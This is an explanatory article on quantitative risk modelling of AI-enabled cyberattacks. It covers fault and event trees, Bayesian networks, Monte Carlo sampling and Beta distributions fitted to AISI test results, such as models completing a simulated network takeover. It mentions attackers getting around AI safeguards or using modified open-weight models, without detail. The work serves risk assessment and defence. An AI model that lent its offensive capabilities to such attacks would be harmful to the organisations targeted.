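# Monte Carlo uncertainty analysis of fault trees and event trees for AI-enabled harm

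## Fault trees, event trees and the case for distributions

Fault trees and event trees are diagrams that break an accident or attack into smaller events whose probabilities analysts can estimate. Monte Carlo uncertainty analysis gives each uncertain input a range of possible values instead of one figure, and produces a range for the answer too. Engineers have used these diagrams to analyse missiles and nuclear plants for decades. Applying them to harm that people cause with the help of AI, such as a ransomware attack in which a language model writes part of the malware, is much newer. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents the fullest published set of such models, built at an organisation called SaferAI. The set has nine models, each of a different kind of cyberattack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*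 (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind them.

### Where the practice comes from

H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in 1962, under a US Air Force contract to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. Event trees got their name in the 1970s from the US reactor safety study WASH-1400 (1975), whose team found that fault trees for a whole nuclear plant grew too large to handle. (Critics later attacked that study's handling of uncertainty.)

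Most of this work builds on the definition of risk in Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). The paper defines risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario that could happen, its likelihood and its consequence. Engineers often reduce this to expected loss, the probability of an event times its cost. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* presents both definitions and measures expected loss in euros per year. But a type of attack that costs $1 million a hundred times a year has the same expected loss as one that costs $10 billion once a century, and few people would call those the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick also extended their definition to cover uncertainty about the likelihoods themselves, which distributions can represent.

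Computer security has had its own version of the fault tree since 1999, when Bruce Schneier described attack trees. The top event in an attack tree is the attacker's success, and the branches are the series of steps that could lead to it.

### Fault trees and their gates

To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts from an unwanted event, called the top event, and asks which combinations of causes would produce it. The analyst then asks the same question about each cause, and continues until the remaining events are ones that someone can quantify. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an AI example whose top event is a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. The tree lists four causes: an AI system produces convincing, personalised fakes; human overseers fail to spot them; automated targeting delivers them to persuadable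 voters; and a platform's recommendation algorithm amplifies them.

A gate is the rule that turns the probabilities of the lower events into the probability of the event above them. An AND gate applies when every lower event has to happen, and its formula is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose an attacker gets into a company's network in 30% of attempts and, once inside, runs malicious code half the time. Both happen in 15% of attempts. The multiplication uses the success rate among attackers who get in, rather than attackers in general, because those who get in are probably more skilled than average or face weaker targets. Murray and colleagues therefore ask their experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the step before.

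An OR gate applies when any one of the lower events is enough. For independent causes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe an attacker who can try both social engineering (tricking a person) and exploiting a software vulnerability. If social engineering works 30% of the time and exploits work 20% of the time, the attacker gets in with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. Adding the two probabilities would give 50%, because it double-counts the cases in which both routes work. The formula assumes that the routes are independent. If they share a step, the analyst has to account for that step once instead of combining the probabilities of the complete routes. The formula also covers only the causes included in the tree. Standard versions add a "leak" probability for everything else. Murray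 and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity and do not claim to have found every route, which tends to make their totals too low.

A reactor valve doesn't pick its way of failing, but an attacker does pick a way of attacking, and for such cases the SaferAI models have a CHOICE gate. Any one route would be enough, yet taking one rules out the others: a thief who smuggles data out through disguised network traffic will not also send an insider with a USB stick, since that would risk exposure. Murray and colleagues define the gate in words. The law of total probability supplies a formula, in which cⱼ is the probability that the attacker picks route j:

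P(success) = c₁ × p₁ + c₂ × p₂ + … + cₙ × pₙ

If the two routes have the same 30% and 20% chances of success, an attacker who picks one at random succeeds 25% of the time, one who always picks the better route succeeds 30% of the time, and one who can try both succeeds 44% of the time.

How the gates group the causes can matter more than the probabilities assigned to them. Touzet and colleagues join their four election causes with one AND and two ORs but no brackets, so the grouping is unclear. Suppose the causes are independent, with invented probabilities of 0.5 for the fakes, 0.2 for the failure of oversight, 0.3 for the targeting and 0.4 for the amplification. If the top event requires the fakes and at least one of the other three causes, its probability is 0.33. If targeting alone or amplification alone is enough, the probability rises to 0.62, though that reading makes little sense,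 since without fakes there would be nothing to target or amplify. If the top event requires the fakes, the failed oversight and at least one means of spreading the fakes, which seems closest to how such a campaign would work, the probability is 0.06, about a tenth of the second figure.

### Event trees, and how the two join

To build an event tree, the analyst starts from one event and works forward, adding a branch for each thing that could happen next. The example in Touzet and colleagues starts when a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, an AI model that can create convincing phishing schemes (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up access). The tree branches first on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks. If someone does, it branches on whether existing defences detect the new method, and if they don't, on whether an attack compromises critical infrastructure.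 The endings range from minor disruption to widespread failure of the power grid.

The probability of each path through the tree is the product of the probabilities along its branches. In an invented example, attackers adapt the model with probability 0.6, defences then miss the new method with probability 0.15, and an attack that gets past them reaches critical infrastructure with probability 0.02. The worst path, in which all three happen, has a probability of 0.6 × 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.0018, or about 1 in 560. The other paths are that nobody adapts the model (0.40), that the defences catch the attack (0.51), and that an attack gets through without reaching infrastructure (0.0882). The four probabilities add up to 1 because exactly one of the paths must happen.

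A fault tree can supply the 0.15. Its top event, "defences miss the attack", occurs if the mail filter lets the message through, with probability 0.25, AND the human backstop fails. The backstop fails if the recipient does not report the message (0.5) OR if the security team does not act on a report in time (0.2). The OR gate gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the AND gate gives 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Touzet and colleagues describe it as typical to use an event tree for the sequence that follows the starting event and fault trees for the failure probabilities of the safety systems along the way.

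### The risk equation

A tree yields a probability, and a decision usually needs an amount of harm. For deliberate misuse, the SaferAI papers get from one to the other with four factors:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The general form has three factors: how often the chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm follows. Murray and colleagues split the first into actors and attempts because AI could affect each separately, by drawing in people who would not otherwise have attacked and by letting each attacker work faster. A fault tree usually sits inside the probability of success, which they break down furthest. The equation, read from left to right, is an event tree that shows only the harmful path.

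*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, describes a small case of this kind. A cybercrime group sends targeted phishing messages to get into the systems of an S&P 500 company. The scenario has six components, from the existence of the group and its attempts through to the economic damage. Some are probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and others are quantities with no such limit, such as the number of attackers or the cost of a breach. A badly wrong guess about a quantity can therefore distort the result much more.

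### What a single best guess hides

Each uncertain input of such a model is a risk factor, and it is subject to two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. For example, nobody may be sure whether 1% or 9% of attempts succeed, and better evidence would narrow that range. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation that remains even when the probabilities are known. If a hundred independent attempts each have a 2% chance of success, two succeed on average, but there is a 13% chance that none do.

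AI risk involves a lot of epistemic uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues attribute this to scarce historical data, outsiders' lack of access to the models, and developers training these systems instead of designing them part by part. The SaferAI models include only this epistemic uncertainty. Each expert estimates the average success rate over attempts that differ in the attacker's skill and the target's defences, and gives a range for where that average might lie. The result is therefore a distribution over the expected loss, and actual yearly losses would vary more widely. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this approach probably understates the risk where losses are fat-tailed, meaning that rare, enormous losses make up much of the total.

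Even without chance variation, a single best guess for each input hides a lot of uncertainty. A made-up ransomware scenario has 60 actors, 15 attempts per actor per year, a 3% chance of success and $300,000 of harm per success. Multiplying these best guesses gives an expected loss of $8.1 million a year. Suppose the analyst is unsure of each figure by a factor of three, with a 50% chance that the best guess is right, a 25% chance that the true value is a third of it, and a 25% chance that it is three times as much. If the four errors are independent, the results are as follows.

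| Expected annual loss | Probability | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| $0.9 million or less | 14.5% | 0.4% |
| $2.7 million | 21.9% | 2.3% |
| $8.1 million | 27.3% | 8.7% |
| $24.3 million | 21.9% | 20.8% |
| $72.9 million | 10.9% | 31.1% |
| $218.7 million | 3.1% | 26.7% |
| $656.1 million | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The mean, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is $25.6 million, more than three times the best-guess answer. The median, the value with half the probability on either side, is still $8.1 million. The result has a 95% chance of being at or below the 95th percentile, which is $72.9 million, and a 5% chance of being at or below the 5th percentile, which is $0.9 million. The range between them, the 90% interval, spans a factor of 81, although no single input was off by more than a factor of three. About two thirds of the mean comes from the three bottom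 rows, which together have a probability of 14.5%.

Using better single numbers instead of distributions would solve part of the problem. Entering the mean of each input (80 actors, 20 attempts, 4%, $400,000) reproduces the $25.6 million exactly, as long as the inputs are independent. But Murray and colleagues note that experts tend to report the most likely value instead of the mean, and they call it statistically unsound to combine such values directly across experts and risk factors. In the example, the product of the best guesses equals the median because each range is symmetrical in ratio terms. With lopsided ranges, the product may not match any useful summary of the result. Single numbers also can't show how likely the expected loss is to be very high. Suppose a regulator tolerates at most a 5% chance that the expected loss exceeds $50 million a year. The best-guess answer of $8.1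 million and the mean of $25.6 million are both well below $50 million, but the chance of exceeding it is 14.5%, as the table shows.

Four inputs with three values each make 81 combinations, few enough to list. The ransomware model that SaferAI put to human experts has ten risk factors, each of which can take any value within a continuous range, so its combinations cannot all be listed. Monte Carlo sampling picks combinations at random instead. Each risk factor has an input distribution, which gives the probabilities of its values. A computer picks one value for every factor according to those probabilities, calculates the result, and repeats this, usually thousands of times. Each set of values is a draw, and the results of all the draws form the outcome distribution. These results are used to calculate the mean and percentiles, and the share of draws above $50 million estimates the probability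 that worries the regulator. The lopsided shape of the table also occurs in practice. When Murray and colleagues ran the ransomware model on their human experts' estimates, the mean of the total risk was above the 75th percentile.

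## Breaking a harm scenario into steps that can be estimated

Before a computer can draw values for a model's risk factors, someone has to define those factors by choosing which harm to model and breaking it into pieces small enough for an expert to estimate numerically. The SaferAI team starts from a causal account of how the harm would happen. Touzet and colleagues complain that people who quantify AI risk tend to start from whatever they can measure instead.

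### Choosing the scenarios

Murray and colleagues define each scenario by its attacker, target and method of attack. They classify attackers using RAND's scale of operational capacity, which runs from OC1 to OC5. An OC1 attacker is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend. OC3 means about ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The team took its targets from US and British government lists of critical infrastructure sectors. Existing lists of attack types were less useful because entries such as "phishing" name only one step of an attack, so the team worked out full sequences with cybersecurity experts.

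In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of actor, target and attack type. They cut these to nine by favouring attacks with a track record and dropping near-duplicates, scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, and unrealistic pairings, such as an amateur attacking critical infrastructure.

| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
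| Invoice fraud | OC1 | Smaller firms, regional banks | Phishing, then altering a genuine invoice |
| Data theft | OC2 | Smaller data-rich organisations | Bought login details, then extortion |
| Credential theft for resale | OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing, then malware that steals passwords |
| Denial of service | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms | Flooding a service with traffic |
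| Ransomware, small firm | OC3 | 75–250 employees | Software flaw, then data theft and encryption |
| Ransomware, large firm | OC3 | Hundreds to a few thousand employees | Same as for the small firm |
| Sabotage, small facility | OC4 | For example, a regional electricity distributor | From office network to control systems |
| Sabotage, large facility | OC4 | Larger critical infrastructure | Same as for the small facility |
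| Espionage | OC5 | Defence, government, communications | Malware that keeps changing form, then data theft |

The ransomware and sabotage scenarios come in pairs so that the team can check whether AI helps attackers take on larger and better-defended victims.

Murray and colleagues left out attacks where they expected AI to matter little, so the share of their nine scenarios in which AI raises the risk can't be used to estimate the share among attacks in general. They also preferred familiar attacks, so the set underrepresents new ones. They accept this, and argue that novel scenarios probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This argument is weaker for longer periods.

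Each scenario is also very narrow. For ransomware against small firms, the team starts from about 700 affiliates, the groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware that someone else develops. It estimates that about 200 of these are groups at the OC3 level, that 80 of those target firms of the right size, that 32 of those both steal and encrypt data, and that about 10 of those break in through a software vulnerability. Each added detail makes the questions easier to answer but excludes more attacks. Adding up the nine results would therefore not give the total risk from cyberattacks, and Murray and colleagues say that covering much more of it would take many more models.

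The team also has to define what counts as one attempt. In the ransomware model, an attempt starts when the group launches an exploit against a particular system, so scanning the internet for vulnerable systems doesn't count. The best guess without AI is 200 attempts per group per year, of which roughly 10%, or about 20, succeed. Murray and colleagues also found a published count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which by their arithmetic would mean about 160,000 attempts per person per year. A group of ten would then make 1.6 million attempts, and 20 successes would be a success rate of 1 in 80,000. Either definition works if everyone uses it consistently, but an analyst who applied the 10% success rate to the 1.6 million attempts would get 160,000 successful attacks per group per year.

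The end of a scenario can be just as hard to define. In the credential theft scenario, the thief's work finishes when the stolen passwords go on sale, but much of the harm happens later, when a buyer uses them. Murray and colleagues model the theft in detail and the later attack only roughly. They suggest that future work could chain models together, using the output of the theft model as input to the ransomware model.

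### From 14 tactics to a chain of steps

Murray and colleagues break each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. It has 14 tactics, which are objectives such as getting into a network or moving between machines, and a longer list of techniques for achieving them. They preferred it to Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain because its larger set of tactics can describe both simple attacks and complex ones by states.

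A tactic becomes a step in the model only if failing at it would end the attack. The small-firm ransomware model keeps 11 of the 14 tactics. It omits persistence, which means keeping access through reboots and password changes, because a group that works quickly can do without it. Even so, a security firm saw persistence in 82% of the ransomware attacks it observed in 2022. The model also omits defence evasion, because attackers need it at almost every step. The other probabilities therefore already include the chance of detection, and a separate factor would count it twice. The model leaves out credential access partly because it overlaps with privilege escalation, the step in which an intruder gains administrator rights.

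Reconnaissance and resource development (finding victims and obtaining tools) remain as steps, with success probabilities of about 100%. A group that finds no victim or has no tools never launches an attempt, so its failure is counted as a reduction in attempts per year. If AI improves this preparation, the experts have to include that effect in the success rates of later steps.

The team breaks a tactic down into techniques only when this helps with the estimates, for example when AI would help more with one technique than another. In the ransomware model, the team splits up the final tactic, impact, because a language model might help with the ransom negotiation but probably not much with the encryption. For attacks by states, the team mostly stays at the level of tactics, since outsiders often don't know which methods a state would use.

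The team did not apply the inclusion rule strictly. According to its notes, ransomware attackers who fail to explore the network might still encrypt some machines blindly, and attackers who fail to get the data out can still encrypt it and demand money. But every step in the model either succeeds or fails, and one failure reduces the harm to zero. Suppose attackers get the data out 70% of the time, and encryption alone does 60% as much harm as encryption plus data theft. The average harm is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 88% of the full amount, but the model would count only 70%. An expert could correct for this by treating partial success as success, but the estimate of harm per success would then have to be lower.

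Murray and colleagues acknowledge that treating each step as a success or failure loses information. An intruder may get in but leave traces that make later detection more likely, or steal only some of the data. The inclusion rule also leaves out tactics that raise the attacker's chances but aren't essential. These simplifications give the experts far fewer numbers to estimate.

### Conditioning each step on the one before

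The probability that the whole attack succeeds is the AND-gate product from the previous section, in which each step's probability is conditional on success at all the earlier steps. An expert estimating the tenth step would have to keep nine earlier successes in mind, so Murray and colleagues ask experts to assume only that the previous step succeeded. They argue that this gives the same overall probability, because an attack that fails at any step fails as a whole.

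Strictly, the argument also requires that nobody can succeed at a step without having succeeded at all the earlier ones, so that success at step nine implies success at steps one to eight. But Murray and colleagues point out that real attackers use the tactics in different orders and repeat some of them.

In an invented example, half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of ten steps 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. A randomly chosen attacker has a 5.4% chance of completing all ten steps. An expert who considers only whether the attacker passed the previous step would give 50% for the first step and 68% for each of the others, which multiply to 1.6%. That estimate is too low because an attacker who has succeeded nine times in a row is almost certainly skilled. An expert who pictures an attacker who has completed every earlier step would avoid the error.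 The total can therefore change by a factor of more than three depending on how experts read the question about each step.

Repeated tactics make the question even harder. An attacker may move between machines many times in one attack, and a method that worked once will probably work again. The expert has to account for all of this in a single probability for the tactic. Murray and colleagues suspect that this lowers the quality of the answers, and suggest splitting such steps further in future.

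### Why a Bayesian network

Murray and colleagues also considered drawing a detailed attack tree of one typical company network, with its actual machines and the routes between them, but decided against it. One network can't represent all the networks that attackers meet, and AI might help a lot against some and very little against others. There is also hardly any data about specific set-ups. Such a tree would need a huge number of estimates, when even the simpler ransomware model requires 50 from each expert, one for each of ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability. With so many estimates and so little data, the model could overfit, meaning that it would reflect accidents in the data.

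The team represents each scenario as a Bayesian network instead. This is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with an arrow from one node to another wherever the second depends directly on the first. The arrows may not form a loop. The nodes that point to a given node are its parents, and each node has a probability distribution for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete set of values:

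P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ given its parents) × P(x₂ given its parents) × … × P(xₙ given its parents)

Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations, but if each event after the first depends only on the one before it, an analyst needs to estimate only 19 probabilities to calculate the probability of every combination.

In the SaferAI models, the starting nodes represent the capability of the AI that attackers use, measured by the hardest task it can complete on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Arrows run from these nodes to the attack steps, the number of actors, the number of attempts, and the harm. Suppose attackers using a weak AI have a 20% chance of getting in and, once in, a 50% chance of running malicious code, while attackers using a strong AI have chances of 40% and 80%. The attack succeeds 10% of the time with the weak AI and 32% of the time with the strong one.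 An analyst who thinks there is a 25% chance that attackers have the strong AI can calculate the overall chance of success as 0.25 × 0.32 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 15.5%.

The network still contains the trees, with AND, OR and CHOICE gates combining the steps. Murray and colleagues explain in the methodology paper that trees alone handle shared causes and uncertain inputs less well. Methods that track the timing of events would need many quantities that people rarely observe. A network can include a common parent, such as the attacker's skill, for steps that tend to succeed or fail together, though the team kept its cyber models simpler.

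The simplified conditioning also limits what this network can calculate. It gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds, but not every probability involving the individual steps, such as how likely an attacker is to have moved between machines if they failed to get any data out.

### Routes that nobody drew

The experts can only estimate the routes in the diagram, and Murray and colleagues set the leak, the probability that covers all other routes, to zero. With a leak, the OR-gate formula for independent routes becomes:

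P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

In Murray and colleagues' example from the previous section, the two routes work 30% and 20% of the time, and a leak of 5% would raise the total only from 44% to 47%. If better defences cut each route to 1%, the total would be 2% without the leak and 7% with it. Setting the leak to zero therefore understates the total most when the known routes are nearly closed, which is also when a developer or regulator would most like to declare a system safe.

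They also set the leak to zero for AND gates, which assumes that an attacker who fails at a required step never gets around it. With ten required steps that each succeed 80% of the time, the attack succeeds 10.7% of the time. If attackers could get around one failure in ten, that would rise to 13.7%.

A better model might also need a leak that grows with the AI's capability, since a more capable AI may find routes that no expert thought of. If so, leaving it out understates the uplift as well as the baseline. It's hard to see how anyone would estimate such a leak, though, and Murray and colleagues say that wholly new kinds of AI-enabled attack need a different approach.

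### Attackers and defenders who respond

The largest omission may be how people react, which could bias the result in either direction. More criminals take up attacks when they become more profitable, and victims spend more on defence as losses mount. If AI doubles the success rate of an attack and nothing else changes, the expected loss doubles. If the extra profit also doubles the number of attackers, the loss quadruples. If better defences instead push the success rate back down to 1.2 times its original level, and the number of attackers stays the same, the loss rises by only 20%.

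Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methodology paper that one could expect more attackers when the probability of success is higher, but that their models don't link the two. They capture part of the attackers' response by asking experts to consider whether AI would attract new attackers. But when a Monte Carlo draw has a high success rate, the number of attackers in that draw doesn't increase accordingly. In the cyber paper, they hold defences fixed because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

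Other reactions are harder to guess. Governments might step in if losses grew large enough. Software companies can use the same AI to find and fix their own vulnerabilities, but attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, and many firms are slow to install fixes. Criminals also change their methods. Murray and colleagues report that the ransomware group Cl0p, once known for both stealing and encrypting data, increasingly only steals it. Their ransomware scenario doesn't cover theft alone, even if the victim pays just as much.

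Such feedback is difficult to add because a Bayesian network can't contain loops. In this loop, success attracts more attackers, who provoke better defences, which reduce success. An analyst could get around this by repeating the network for successive months, but would then need many more estimates. Murray and colleagues chose a static network because they look only one year ahead and have little data. Feedback matters less over such a short period, since most defences take time to change.

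A partial remedy is to model the attacker's decision. To forecast whether an adversary will act, *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) separately estimates the chance of success the adversary would need and the chance it expects. Both are uncertain, so the forecast is the probability that the expected chance exceeds the needed one. Suppose a typical group needs a 40% chance and expects 30%, and the difference between the two has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The group attacks with probability 31%. If AI raises the expected chance to 55%, that probability becomes 77%, and the number of active groups rises by a factor of 2.5. This would supply the missing link between success and the number of attackers, but it requires estimating two more quantities that outsiders can't observe.

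### Asking for the total directly

A much simpler alternative is to skip the tree. An analyst could tell cybersecurity experts everything known about a new AI model and ask how much damage they expect per year. The experts could then consider profits, defences, new kinds of attack and anything else they think is important, including things that benchmark scores don't capture. Trees are very useful to nuclear engineers because they know how the parts of a plant fit together, and no expert could do the whole calculation in their head. Multiplying the number of attackers by attempts per attacker, success rate and damage per successful attack adds much less knowledge. If that calculation omits a factor that could change the answer several-fold, estimating the other factors carefully won't correct the error.

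Narrow questions aren't preferable just because experts agree on them more easily. If experts agree about every step but still disagree about the total, they disagree about how the steps fit together. In that case, the analysts who build the tree choose one structure without settling the disagreement.

Murray and colleagues give better arguments in the methodology paper. A narrow question is easier to answer well because a broad one requires the expert to weigh many factors at once. A tree also shows where the risk comes from, so defenders can see which step needs stronger defenses and researchers can see which uncertainty matters most. A single figure for the total risk doesn't show this. An expert could add an explanation, but others would find it harder to identify exactly where they disagree with the expert.

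Breaking a scenario into finer steps can make a model less accurate. An expert estimating whether a state would get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often states manage it by any route, but can't do so when estimating one specific technique. If each expert also imagines a different way of carrying out each step, the combined numbers may not describe any attack that could really happen. Broad questions can have a similar problem, since one expert's estimate of annual damage might include sabotage by states while another's covers only crime.

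Whether multiplying estimates for each step is more accurate than estimating the scenario's overall probability directly depends a lot on whether the errors in the steps cancel out. Suppose an expert's estimates for ten steps are each typically wrong by a factor of 1.3. If the errors are independent, some estimates are too high and others too low, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.3. If all ten are wrong in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of almost 14. A direct estimate that is wrong by a factor of five would be worse than the first result and better than the second. Errors in the same direction are a concern because an expert who reads too much into a benchmark score will probably do so at every step.

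Experiments haven't settled whether decomposition improves estimates. The textbook *Uncertain Judgements* cites studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996 as evidence that finer questions produce better judgments than asking for the overall distribution. Those studies are old and may not apply to a chain of ten attack steps. Gomez and colleagues mention that Armstrong (2006) used empirical tests by MacGregor (2001) to identify the situations in which decomposition improved accuracy, which suggests that the benefit depends on the problem.

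Their own experiment shows how much the two kinds of answer can differ. In April 2019 they brought 96 people into a laboratory and asked about three events in the following 30 days: whether Theresa May would call an election, whether the head of Coca-Cola would announce a marijuana-based drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition. Participants first gave a direct forecast. They then estimated the chance of success each person would need and the chance each person had, and gave the direct forecast again. Their pay depended partly on how accurate their forecasts were.

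About 30% of the 288 initial forecasts contradicted the participant's own later answers. For example, a participant might say that May probably wouldn't call an election, then put her chance of success above the level at which they thought she would call one. Nearly 64% of participants contradicted themselves at least once. Working through the parts didn't help much. Only 12.8% of the inconsistent forecasts became consistent the second time, and 3.5% of the consistent ones became inconsistent. People don't reliably combine the parts in their heads, which is a reason to use a formula. But a consistent forecast can still be wrong, and answering two questions about a famous person's decision is very different from analysing a ransomware attack with ten risk factors.

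*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a procedure for AI forecasters that combines the two methods. One forecaster splits the main question into up to five subquestions. Others answer these without knowing the main question, and the first then makes the overall forecast using their answers as additional input, without having to multiply them together. Cybersecurity experts could similarly give their own estimate of the annual damage after seeing the tree's. If their figure were ten times the tree's, they would have to say which step they thought was wrong or what the tree had left out. SaferAI has not yet run such a comparison.

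## Where the input distributions come from

Analysts need an input distribution for each risk factor in the tree. For some factors, they can count how often an AI system succeeds in a test, or compare people working with and without AI in an experiment. They estimate the risk without AI mostly from records of past incidents. Many factors have no measurements, so analysts ask experts or, more recently, language models for estimates.

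### Turning a count of successes into a distribution

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

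The obvious estimate of the success rate is 30%, but a model with a true rate of 20% or 50% could easily produce the same result. To turn the count into a distribution, an analyst starts with a prior, which states what they believed before the test. A uniform prior treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the true rate is p, the chance of 3 successes and 7 failures is proportional to p³ × (1 − p)⁷. Multiplying the prior by this expression, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives a member of the Beta family, a set of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. In general:

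s successes in n attempts → Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1), with mean (s + 1) / (n + 2)

With a uniform prior, 3 successes in 10 attempts give a Beta(4, 8) distribution for the success probability. Its mean is 0.33, and its 95% interval, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, runs from about 0.11 to 0.61. The mean is a little above the observed rate of 0.30 because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra success and one extra failure.

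AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that AISI soon received a newer version of the same model, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That gives Beta(7, 5), with a mean of 0.58 and a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.83. This interval overlaps a lot with the earlier version's, but if the two success rates are independent, there is a 90% chance that the newer version's is higher. Pooling the results into 9 successes in 20 attempts would give a narrower interval around a rate that is probably wrong for both versions.

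The choice of prior makes little difference to these results, but it matters a lot when every attempt fails. After 0 successes in 10 attempts, the uniform prior gives a mean of 8.3%. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, adds half a success and half a failure to the data and gives 4.5%. Switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior would therefore almost halve the expected loss without any new evidence. A similar problem arises when a model passes every attempt. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in a separate AISI test suite every time, so those tasks can't be used to estimate how much harder a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

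The Beta distribution also reflects only chance variation across ten attempts on one network. The newer version finished AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, half its rate on The Last Ones. For an analyst estimating the success rate across thousands of companies, these results are closer to a sample of two networks than to a sample of 20 attempts.

Unlike separate estimates for each step, a test of the whole attack measures the product at the AND gate directly, so analysts don't have to work out how success at one step affects the next. But a distribution based on completed attacks ignores partial success. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, so its seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18 steps, yet they count the same as attempts that failed at once.

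### From the test to the field

AISI's networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models aren't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI still listed all these gaps in July 2026. Its attacks also start inside the network, so the 33% is conditional on the attacker already having access. An analyst has to multiply it by the probability of gaining access, which these tests don't measure.

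Some differences could make the success rate higher in real attacks than in the test. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better. Criminals also work alongside the AI, and can look for weak targets instead of attacking the network a tester built. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has gained access.

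Safeguards are another difference. AISI directed the model to attack, while a criminal who uses a commercial AI service may run into refusals or lose their account. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model, which anyone can download. This assumption is safer for capabilities that are several months old, since open-weight models trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests in 2025. AISI later found a smaller gap.

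Tests against defended networks are starting to appear. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen had models attack a defended corporate network without supporting software, starting from first access and trying to gain full administrator control. Only Claude Mythos succeeded. The headline suggests that the ranking of the models no longer held once inexpensive software was added. If so, a model's success rate on its own is a poor guide to what it can do with good tools.

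Sceptics also argue that GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's release didn't lead to a catastrophe, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026). On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence that success rates in tests overstate the danger, but it's weak evidence about ordinary crime, because ransomware attacks on small firms could rise sharply without anyone calling it a catastrophe.

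An analyst can represent all this with a second uncertain factor, the ratio of the field rate to the test rate. Suppose this ratio is equally likely to take any value between 0.05 and 0.5. Multiplying it by the Beta(4, 8) distribution gives an average field rate of 9.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. If AISI ran thousands more attempts and found that the test rate was exactly 33%, the standard deviation would fall only to 4.3 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the ratio, which more runs of the same test can't reduce.

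### A trial that might show no effect

Controlled trials measure how much AI helps people, which is closer to the input required for a misuse model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests.

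The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 managed this, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. With uniform priors, the success rates have the distributions Beta(5, 74) and Beta(6, 72), which give a 36% chance that AI raised the rate. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the two figures match by coincidence).

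They therefore ran a further analysis, which they had not planned in advance, that combined the results of all five tasks in the trial. It estimates that people with AI succeed at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as often as people without it (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1. The trial can therefore give either a 36% or an 85.5% chance that AI helps, depending on which analysis the modeller uses. The combined analysis uses more of the data, and people with AI did get further through the tasks, but it assumes that success at one task is informative about the others.

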